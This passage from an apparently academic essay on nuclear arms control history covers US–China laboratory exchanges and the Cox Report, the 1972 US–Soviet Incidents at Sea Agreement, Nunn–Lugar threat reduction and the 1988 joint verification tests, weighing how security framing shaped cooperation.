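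Both sides also had reason to be wary of sharing the lock itself. American engineers who explained a modern PAL might have taught a potential enemy how to defeat the PALs on American weapons. Chinese leaders who accepted an American device would have had to trust that it contained no hidden means of disabling their weapons. To reassure them, the Americans might have had to reveal the details they wanted to protect. Ding expects only long cooperation to overcome this kind of difficulty.

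### The laboratory exchanges

Some cooperation did develop. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the Chinese weapons programme, arranged many of the early contacts. In 1988 he brought five scientists to Los Alamos from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. One was Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

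Two years later, five Americans toured Lop Nur and several of the academy's other sites. Their hosts knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked on foreign intelligence. In February 1994, a Chinese delegation led by General Qian Shaojun asked to see the American test site in Nevada in return, but the Energy Department refused.

Hecker made his first two visits to China that year. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, leaving its weapons materials poorly guarded, and he wanted to know whether China's were at similar risk. He found little sign of turmoil, but security was lax at the civilian institute he toured. In October the academy's scientists told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. He did not know that the academy was carrying one out that week. A later history that he cites describes it as a step toward more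 advanced warheads, which eventually let China put several on one missile. In 1996 China said it had tested a device with the less sensitive explosives. So his hosts had told him part of the truth, since the same series of tests made the arsenal both safer and more capable.

After the October visit, Hecker recommended starting with basic scientific research as the best way to build trust. He also proposed work on guarding nuclear materials and on weapons safety, in which his hosts had shown particular interest. In July the State Department had approved exchanges between the laboratories, but it limited the first projects to preventing proliferation and to guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies oversaw them. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan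 and North Korea.

These controls weakened the relationships the programme depended on. The Energy Department brought in more of its laboratories and China brought in its civilian institutes, and the Los Alamos scientists lost their close ties with Chinese weapons designers. The two sides began workshops in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for protecting nuclear materials, but they had barely begun to discuss weapons safety.

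### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including details of the W-88, which American submarines carry. The committee concluded in its report, first issued in classified form in January 1999, that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

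In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. The Times later admitted its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

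A panel of other security experts under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence, took a more measured view. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work, but thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting that these contacts might help with safety, command and control, and nonproliferation.

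Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory and promoted the exchanges, so he is not a neutral witness, but he accepts the panel's finding that China spied and calls Lee's security violations "egregious". The fear of espionage therefore had a basis, but this does not show whether the exchanges gave China any secrets. The Cox Report's critics at Stanford University complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources.

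Immediately afterwards, Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. In this case, a security argument ended a cooperative programme that other security officials had defended as a way to reduce nuclear danger. This supports the probabilistic version of the claim about security framing more directly than anything in the hotline or test ban negotiations.

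### Did politics or missing trust stop the transfer?

A simpler explanation than Ding's is that American politics kept PALs from China. The 1982 refusal fits this explanation better than his, and it came eight years before his China case begins. American officials had been describing the basic idea of a PAL in public for two decades. If complexity had been the only obstacle, the Energy Department could have offered China a general account like the one Moscow had received. Hecker mentions no such offer, only a refusal on legal grounds.

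Politics also explains what happened after 1999. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he supported resuming work with the American laboratories, but General Qian wanted a letter from a senior Energy Department official stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, favoured resuming the exchanges. He could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because officials still believed the Cox Report. China would not give way either. Many Chinese had concluded from the report that their celebrated weapons scientists had relied on stolen American work, and Hu said it had hurt both him and Qian personally. The two governments could not agree on the letter's wording, even though scientists on both sides had known each other for a decade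 and wanted to work together.

The political explanation fits Russia less well. In the 1990s the same American laboratories shared complex safety technology with Russian weapons scientists, partly through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, although Russia had far more warheads aimed at the United States than China did. Ding can attribute this to the much closer working relationship between American and Russian engineers. But the US government was also more afraid that Russia would lose control of its weapons, and American scientists could work with Russians as peers, while China had more to learn and less to offer. By Hecker's count, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, against about 45 for China. Comparing the two countries therefore cannot show how much trust mattered apart from politics.

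The need for trust helps explain why official permission was not enough. Even the exchanges' strongest American supporter planned to begin with basic science and reach weapons safety later. If Congress had never investigated the laboratories, the engineers would still have needed years of contact before they could discuss a modern lock. The interagency controls slowed this process by limiting what the engineers could work on and with whom.

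Political decisions look like the main reason China got no help with PALs. They blocked the first request, narrowed the exchanges that followed and then ended them. Ding's theory better explains what engineers can share once their governments let them work together. China is a poor test of that part of the theory, because the exchanges ended before the two sides could find out whether they trusted each other enough.

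Cooperation continued where it was less sensitive. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 a nuclear security training centre planned with American help opened in Beijing. Hecker believes that these civilian projects also improved security at China's weapons sites, but American scientists had lost the direct contact they needed to check. Meanwhile, Russian weapons institutes kept working with the Chinese academy. In Russian publications, Hecker found extensive joint research on subjects relevant to nuclear weapons, but little sign of work on keeping the weapons safe.

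## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies kept up the kind of regular professional contact that the American and Chinese weapons laboratories lost. In May 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for warships and military aircraft that met on or over the high seas. Their admirals then met almost every year to review each other's complaints, even through the worst periods of the later Cold War.

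### Games of chicken

Early in the Cold War, the most dangerous encounters took place in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to take photographs and locate radars. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites an estimate that more than 200 American airmen were lost in these encounters. From the early 1960s, satellites took over some of this work. Meanwhile, the Soviet navy, which had mostly stayed near its own coast, began sending ships all over the world.

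Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers and got in their way while they were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Crews aimed weapons, fired flares and dazzled the other side with searchlights. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken", according to a paper by the historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Zumwalt had taken part himself in 1962, when he commanded a destroyer in the Baltic, and he admitted that "it took two to play the game". The Soviets objected most to American jets that flew low over their ships. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, also accused American pilots of shadowing cargo ships to intimidate them.

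On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, and a second Soviet destroyer hit it the next day. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested considering whether to let the Navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea. The Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March 1968, while Winkler dates it to 16 April. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The Soviet government still did not take up the offer of talks.

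### Why Moscow agreed to talk

On 10 November 1970, the Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for talks, when a foreign ministry official told the American embassy that "competent organs" were ready to meet. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with a British carrier in the Mediterranean, killing members of the Soviet crew. Winkler doubts that the collision changed Moscow's position, because no bureaucracy reacts so quickly. Moscow was also about to release an American general whose plane had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake. Winkler thinks this affair merely gave the Soviets a convenient moment to accept.

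One Soviet officer gave a more practical reason. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, tried to talk to a young Soviet commander who was so nervous that his hands shook. A senior Soviet captain explained that the navy had grown very fast and had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties, who knew the weapons. Their superiors worried that some lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill to stay out of trouble. Two decades later, Congdon remembered the captain saying, "Hence, we decided to invite you here to implement some controls."

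Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most. A Soviet exercise in 1970 put more than 200 ships to sea around the world. If two ships collided in crowded waters, others might join in before anyone in Moscow or Washington could stop them. The two navies had also begun to spy on each other in similar ways, using ships and aircraft that the other could easily harass, so both would benefit from rules. Détente, which Wæver saw as a form of desecuritization, made an agreement easier to reach but left the fleets as heavily armed as before.

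Winkler adds that the Soviet Union had a growing merchant fleet that Western navies could threaten, and that the Soviet navy wanted prestige. It had long ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and no other Soviet service had a formal relationship with its American counterpart. These explanations rest almost entirely on American evidence. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's later book *Incidents at Sea*, complains that Winkler uses virtually no Russian sources.

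### Two rounds of talks

John Warner, the under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. The Soviet hosts assured the Americans that their own navy would run the visit and spare the delegation the usual obstacles. The two sides reached a provisional understanding that met the main American objectives, partly because the Soviets agreed to put off subjects Warner had no authority to discuss. Most of these concerned encounters between aircraft.

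Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with them. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, of the National Security Council staff, thought a formal agreement was probably in the American interest, but he wanted a study first so that the American position would "adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests" (Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*). A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered the study from a group chaired by the Defense Department that included the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

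The security establishment therefore controlled the American side of the negotiation and judged the proposal by its effect on military operations. This was security framing but not securitization, because neither memorandum describes collisions at sea as a threat to the nation's existence.

The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before President Nixon left for a summit in Moscow. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, had expected the summit to produce a deal because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May.

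### The rules, and the distance they left out

The agreement bound captains to the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the further rules it set for encounters between the two navies:

- Ships stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and a ship that is watching another does not embarrass or endanger it.
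- Ships do not hinder the other side's formations, and they keep well clear of vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Formations do not manoeuvre in recognized shipping lanes.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Ships in sight of each other use agreed signals, and they signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines.
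- Pilots approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution. They do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any actions at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. The navies also drew up signals so that captains could tell each other what they intended to do.

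The Soviet delegates wanted a numerical rule instead of "well clear" and proposed fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. American naval intelligence objected that this would favour the Soviet Union. American warships were open to visitors during hundreds of foreign port calls, so the Soviets had other chances to look at them. Soviet ships were much less accessible, and a distance rule would have kept American observers away from them at sea too. American officials also worried about setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way.

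A security objection defeated part of a proposal, but the rest of the agreement survived because the Soviets gave way. They signed on the understanding that they could raise the subject again, and did so at later annual meetings. Americans who attended told Winkler that the proposal was probably harmless and addressed a real concern. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, sees it as an attempt to win a concession on where American forces could operate.

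The dispute continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, complained that the agreement still gave no distances. Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, argued in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the American position may be out of date. Ships and aircraft no longer need to be close to watch each other, and radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure. American captains also have a duty to defend their ships against a show of hostile intent, and a fixed limit could help them judge whether a fast, low pass signals such intent.

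### Luggage, saltines and seltzer

Each navy sent its complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Unresolved cases went to the annual review, which the two countries took turns hosting. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation that there would be "no posturing, no bragging, and no looking down our noses at the Russians". He also told them not to try to learn any secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right.

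Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, the head of the Soviet delegation, arrived without his luggage, which had missed a connection in New York. When he asked where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people how honest Weinel was (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

The navies kept the details of the reviews to themselves. The American navy had a stamp for the papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and saying he would be punished. The diplomat called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues". Such an admission was easier to make because it would not appear in the newspapers.

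Both sides made concessions. John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans changed how their fighters met Soviet bombers that flew out to observe American exercises.

The meetings came under strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980, according to American complaints, Soviet ships and aircraft repeatedly broke the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then accuse the United States of breaching the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with such violations. Cifrino prevailed, and the American delegation went to Moscow, where Soviet officers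 kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans refused lavish entertainment outside the capital. Under Reagan, the meetings remained cordial and, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, kept this "saltines and seltzer" style.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, commander of the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The harassment stopped, and at the next review the Soviet delegates discussed it openly. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, the secretary of defense delayed the review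 by six months but did not cancel it.

### Were there fewer incidents?

Those who have studied the agreement think encounters became safer. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. McKinney reports Winkler's finding that the number and severity of incidents fell sharply. In 1985, Lehman said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

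The figures are harder to use than these verdicts suggest. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. But Winkler's history, according to Bogart's *Book Review*, lists only some 250 encounters from 1945 to 1972, or about nine a year, and more than 300 from then until 2016, or about seven a year. The two sets of numbers plainly measure different things. The book's later total also includes incidents with China, so the rate for the Soviet Union and Russia alone fell by more than these averages imply. A formal channel for complaints also gives navies a reason to record incidents they might once have ignored.

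Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped in late 1968 and 1969, after the first American complaints, and rose again in 1970. A comparison that starts from the early 1970s may therefore exaggerate the effect of the rules. Détente could also have caused some of the decline after the agreement.

Better evidence comes from times when US–Soviet relations were tense. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean supporting opposite sides, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. In 1983, when relations were at one of their lowest points since the Cuban missile crisis, the harassment stopped after a protest. These cases are hard to attribute to a friendly political climate, but they don't prove that the rules kept the peace, since both governments had other reasons to be careful.

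### A change in the form of confrontation

In *Beyond Competition*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk, Wuhan University historian Yuan Zhang argues from American records that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their own strategy than about solving a shared problem. On this reading, the agreement did not ease tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

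Much of the negotiating record fits the claim that security framing allows only shallow agreements. The Americans refused fixed distances so that they could keep collecting intelligence. They also insisted on excluding encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviet navy gained recognition as an equal from a stronger rival. Both navies kept following each other's fleets, which the rules made safer. Neither gave up much except a form of harassment that also endangered its own crews.

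Zhang is right that each side pursued its own interest, but Schelling would have expected that, and it probably helped the agreement last. Zhang is also right that tension continued, but the negotiators were trying to prevent a collision from starting a fight, and they could succeed at that while the rivalry went on.

The agreement covered only the high seas, so its limits showed most clearly near the coast. In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage. At the agreement's review that summer, a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and advised Washington to back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged that warships may pass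 peacefully through territorial waters without permission. According to McKinney, the unspoken other half of the bargain was that the United States stopped sending ships to assert that right.

### The agreement with Russia today

Russia inherited the agreement, and the two navies have continued to meet, though sometimes several years apart. Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, but the navies still held reviews in Newport in July 2017 and in Moscow in July 2018 (U.S. Navy, 2018). They met in Moscow again on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Russian aircraft had by then resumed some of their earlier practices. In April 2016, two Russian attack jets made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, and the Americans photographed and filmed them.

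The agreement survived the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Winkler wrote in December 2023 that it was still in place. It is less clear whether the annual reviews have resumed since the invasion. In February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a separate channel, the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

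### Why similar rules have worked less well with China

The United States and China already have most of the same provisions on paper. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up private annual meetings but contained no detailed rules of behaviour. The American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they sounded like the Cold War. In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including the American and Chinese navies, reaffirmed a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The code's signals came from the American–Soviet system. That November the two defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming weapons. They added rules for aircraft ten months later.

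Dangerous encounters have nonetheless continued, mostly in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in which it has special rights over resources. The United States holds that foreign forces may operate and gather intelligence there without permission. China regards such activity as a threat to its security and claims the right to restrict it. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

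Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have prevented these incidents, because China harasses American ships and aircraft on purpose, hoping that the added danger will persuade the United States to do less surveillance. Soviet admirals worried that a young captain would start a fight by mistake, but Chinese officers, according to the two analysts, consider that risk small and manageable. One of them told American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people, "but we care about national security more".

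The other conditions of 1972 were also missing when Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012. China could not spy on the United States as widely as the United States spied on China, so it had less to gain from protecting surveillance. Relations were also getting worse. Redden and Saunders noted that Beijing had framed the matter narrowly as one of sovereignty and security, which gave military and paramilitary bodies more influence in the debate than interests such as shipping. This somewhat supports the view that security framing makes cooperation less likely. But the Soviet navy also treated the subject as a security matter, and it wanted rules because it feared an accident, whereas China's main worry was the surveillance itself.

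Pedrozo opposes a new US–China agreement altogether. He argues that navies could not settle the legal dispute and that China would use the talks to demand that American forces keep their distance. Much of the harassment comes from civilian patrol ships and fishing boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. He also argues that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing and perhaps its budget. Redden and Saunders expected almost the opposite, because the navy already won public support and resources by confronting the Americans.

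Some of this reasoning is now dated. Pedrozo counted 11 American aircraft carriers and none for China, which has since commissioned three. Redden and Saunders thought that Chinese interests might move closer to American ones over 10 to 15 years, as China's navy operated farther from home. That period is nearly over, and there was little sign of the change in 2023. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the region, said of Chinese crews that year, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive".

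A government that releases a video of an incident to win over foreign opinion also makes it harder for the other side to admit fault in private. Winkler wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that commanders now tend to learn of an alleged offence by their own side from social media. After the publicity over a Chinese fighter's close approach to an American B-52 bomber, he thought a Chinese admiral would be unlikely to admit to bad flying in a similar case. American and Soviet newspapers also traded accusations before 1972, so governments can give up the habit of accusing each other in public.

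Winkler also pointed out that Warner and Gorshkov signed for their governments, while the agreements with China bind only the defence ministries. Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan. In November 2023 Xi Jinping agreed to reopen the military channels. Winkler suggested that the two presidents sign a maritime safety agreement themselves, to make the meetings more likely to continue through the next crisis.

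McKinney would instead start with the legal dispute and proposes a bargain like the one at Jackson Hole. China would openly accept the American view of freedom of navigation, and the United States would quietly stop demonstrating it. The Soviet Union needed the same freedom of passage as the United States because its fleet sailed all over the world. Pedrozo thought China might change its position for the same reason once its navy operated globally, but that until then it wanted American surveillance in its zone to end completely.

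## Nunn–Lugar and the laboratory exchanges with Russia

The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a Soviet navy that was growing stronger, but by the autumn of 1991 American officials were more worried about Soviet weakness. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, the republics were breaking away, and nobody knew who would control the nuclear weapons. Congress responded with the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually called Nunn–Lugar after its sponsors, senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Under this law, the Defense Department paid to guard, move and destroy weapons that the Soviet Union had built for use against the United States. Weapons scientists from the two countries also began a separate exchange on warhead safety, which grew out of two joint nuclear tests in 1988.

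### The danger in 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, it had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A CIA list from September 1991 showed 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia (Blanton and Savranskaya, *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, 2016). That December, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could lose control of as many as 250.

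Soviet nuclear security had relied on the secret police and on isolating the sites and the people who worked there. As those controls weakened, many facilities were left with little protection of their own, and in 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported concerns about "holes in the fence". The scientists could also sell what they knew. In July 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, told President Boris Yeltsin that staff at the two main weapons design centres had not received that month's pay. Two years later the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee warned that the specialists were desperate and that the safety of the arsenal was at risk.

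Moscow also worried about the other republics. In January 1992 Yeltsin told the American secretary of state that Russia was considering disabling missiles outside its borders by switching a minor component during routine maintenance.

### From aid to defence spending

The first attempt to fund aid failed. In the autumn of 1991 Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, proposed letting the president spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, much of it humanitarian. The American economy was weak, and on 5 November Harris Wofford won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on needs at home. Few members of Congress wanted to defend giving Pentagon money to a recent enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan that month.

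Nunn then worked with Lugar on a measure limited to weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President Bush signed the final version on 12 December. The law allowed him to take up to $400 million from the defence budget. In it, Congress declared that helping to safeguard and destroy Soviet weapons was in "the national security interests of the United States". Congress listed the dangers as unstable control of the weapons among the republics, theft or sale, and the spread of weapons and know-how abroad.

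Congress also required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons, forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs, and keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones. William Perry, who oversaw the programme as secretary of defense in the mid-1990s, later said it had bought more security per dollar than any weapons system ever built.

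Comparing these two proposals comes close to testing the effect of framing while the rivalry stayed constant. They were weeks apart, drew on the same budget for the same recipient and shared a sponsor. Congress rejected the first, which looked like foreign aid, and passed the second, which looked like defence. The comparison is imperfect because the second proposal was also cheaper and paid for different things, and Aspin too had warned about Soviet nuclear weapons. Still, a security argument probably helped win money for cooperation after a humanitarian argument had failed.

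The main security objection in Moscow came from Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence. In March 1992 he wrote to Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons in order to bring them under American control. He suggested approaching European governments instead, but also thought some agreements with Washington could benefit both sides.

### Blankets, railway cars and silos

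Spending started slowly. In July 1992 the congressional audit office (GAO) reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects. The first help Russia accepted was armoured blankets to protect warheads returning by train from the other republics. American engineers had shown the Russians that the blankets could stop a bullet. Later deliveries included railway cars, emergency equipment and containers for the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads. In 1994 an American team removed more than half a ton of weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Kazakhstan.

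Ukraine was the hardest case. It wanted security assurances and compensation before it gave up its warheads, while Russia delayed its own treaty commitments until Ukraine acted. In January 1994 the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed on terms that included security assurances for Ukraine and fuel for its reactors. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

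Blanton and Savranskaya argue that Ukraine could not have kept its warheads safely in any case. They cite a 1994 paper by Vitaly Kataev, a Russian defence industry official, who wrote that the warheads had a service life of 12 years and that some in Ukraine were close to the limit. Kataev may be right about their service life, but he was writing for Russia, which wanted the warheads back.

By March 2012, annual American spending on this kind of work had grown from $400 million to more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Moon (2017), in *CTR Symposium*, gives the programme's official totals as of 12 February 2010:

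| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,522 |
| Silos for long-range missiles eliminated | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 651 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 32 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 |

Deactivating a warhead does not necessarily mean dismantling it. Arms control treaties also required Russia to eliminate many of these missiles and submarines, so the totals include some work it might have done without American money, though later and more slowly.

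None of the 250 warheads in Cheney's warning is known to have gone missing. Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn–Lugar much of the credit, which is too generous for the first months, because the Russian military had brought the smaller, more portable tactical weapons back to Russia by May 1992, before Washington had committed most of the money. The programme deserves more credit for the later removals and the improvements in security that followed.

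### An inventory the Americans could not see

In one of the most sensitive projects, the Pentagon helped Russia keep track of its warheads. According to the Stimson Center, the 12th Main Directorate, which looks after warheads for the Russian defence ministry, recorded each weapon's history in a paper "passport" that travelled with it. Storage sites sent reports to headquarters by secure fax. A full count took two to three weeks, too long to check a report that a warhead had disappeared.

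In 1995 American specialists showed the directorate a computer system filled with invented records, which were based on old, unclassified information about Russian sites. The Russians were interested but feared that the software might allow hidden access and that the buildings might be open to electronic eavesdropping. After weeks of talks, the American company Oracle let Russian experts read its code in a secure room in California, without electronics or pen and paper. The Pentagon paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms. The Russian ministry x-rayed the hardware, reviewed the software and supplied its own encryption.

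The Americans also worried that Russia might use the system to manage warheads ready for launch. The Pentagon had to be satisfied that this would not happen before the system could extend to storage bunkers at missile bases. Russia gave assurances that the system would cover only stored warheads.

The system eventually reached 42 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. The Russians said it cut the time needed for a full count to a couple of hours. American officials could not check this, because Russia did not let them into the Moscow control centre after construction ended. The United States had paid for a safeguard against theft without learning how many warheads Russia had or where each one was. Unlike Baruch's and Eisenhower's proposals, which required Moscow to open up to outsiders, the system let Russia keep this information to itself.

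### The joint tests of 1988

The laboratories had first learned to work this way before the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1974 the superpowers signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to compare their methods on real explosions. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), and the second at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, that September. Scientists from both countries brought instruments to both tests.

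The Americans wanted to determine a bomb's yield by measuring the shock wave close to the explosion. Engineers lowered a cable into the ground nearby, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed it gave the yield. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up an electromagnetic pulse containing secrets about the weapon. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons designer, recalled that it was hard even to explain the concern without disclosing something sensitive. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which the yield measurement did not need. Avrorin's account is in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023), a collection of interviews with participants from both countries.

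The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set*. According to the James Martin Center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, the comparison of monitoring methods helped the governments settle the verification rules for the treaty, which took effect in 1990. Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring methods.

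Scientists outside government also experimented with verification. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, tells Hughes in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts* that he had worked with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov on using seismic instruments to verify a test ban. In July 1989 the Soviet government let Cochran's team hold a radiation detector near a nuclear warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea. The detector identified uranium and plutonium without revealing the details of the warhead's design. Cochran (1989) complained that the American government had opposed the experiment and prejudged the results of further research. Here the resistance on security grounds came from Washington. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and detectors of this kind threatened that policy.

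### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

In 1990 and 1991, contacts from the joint tests led to American visits to Sarov and Snezhinsk, the closed cities that housed the two Soviet design centres. The directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in February 1992. That December, Russian specialists who had come to Los Alamos to discuss storing nuclear material asked to talk separately about dismantling warheads. They said dismantlement was on schedule but that some problems might slow it down.

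Los Alamos asked Washington for permission to respond and waited. David Nokes of Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American warheads, recalled that many officials still saw Russia as the enemy and that the bureaucracy was "geared to preventing collaboration". Sandia went ahead on a small scale, with $1 million of its own weapons funds and State Department approval for joint seminars. By the end of September 1993 the laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all. This experience made a formal agreement easier to negotiate. Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the American secretary of energy, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement on 16 December 1994, and it took effect the following June.

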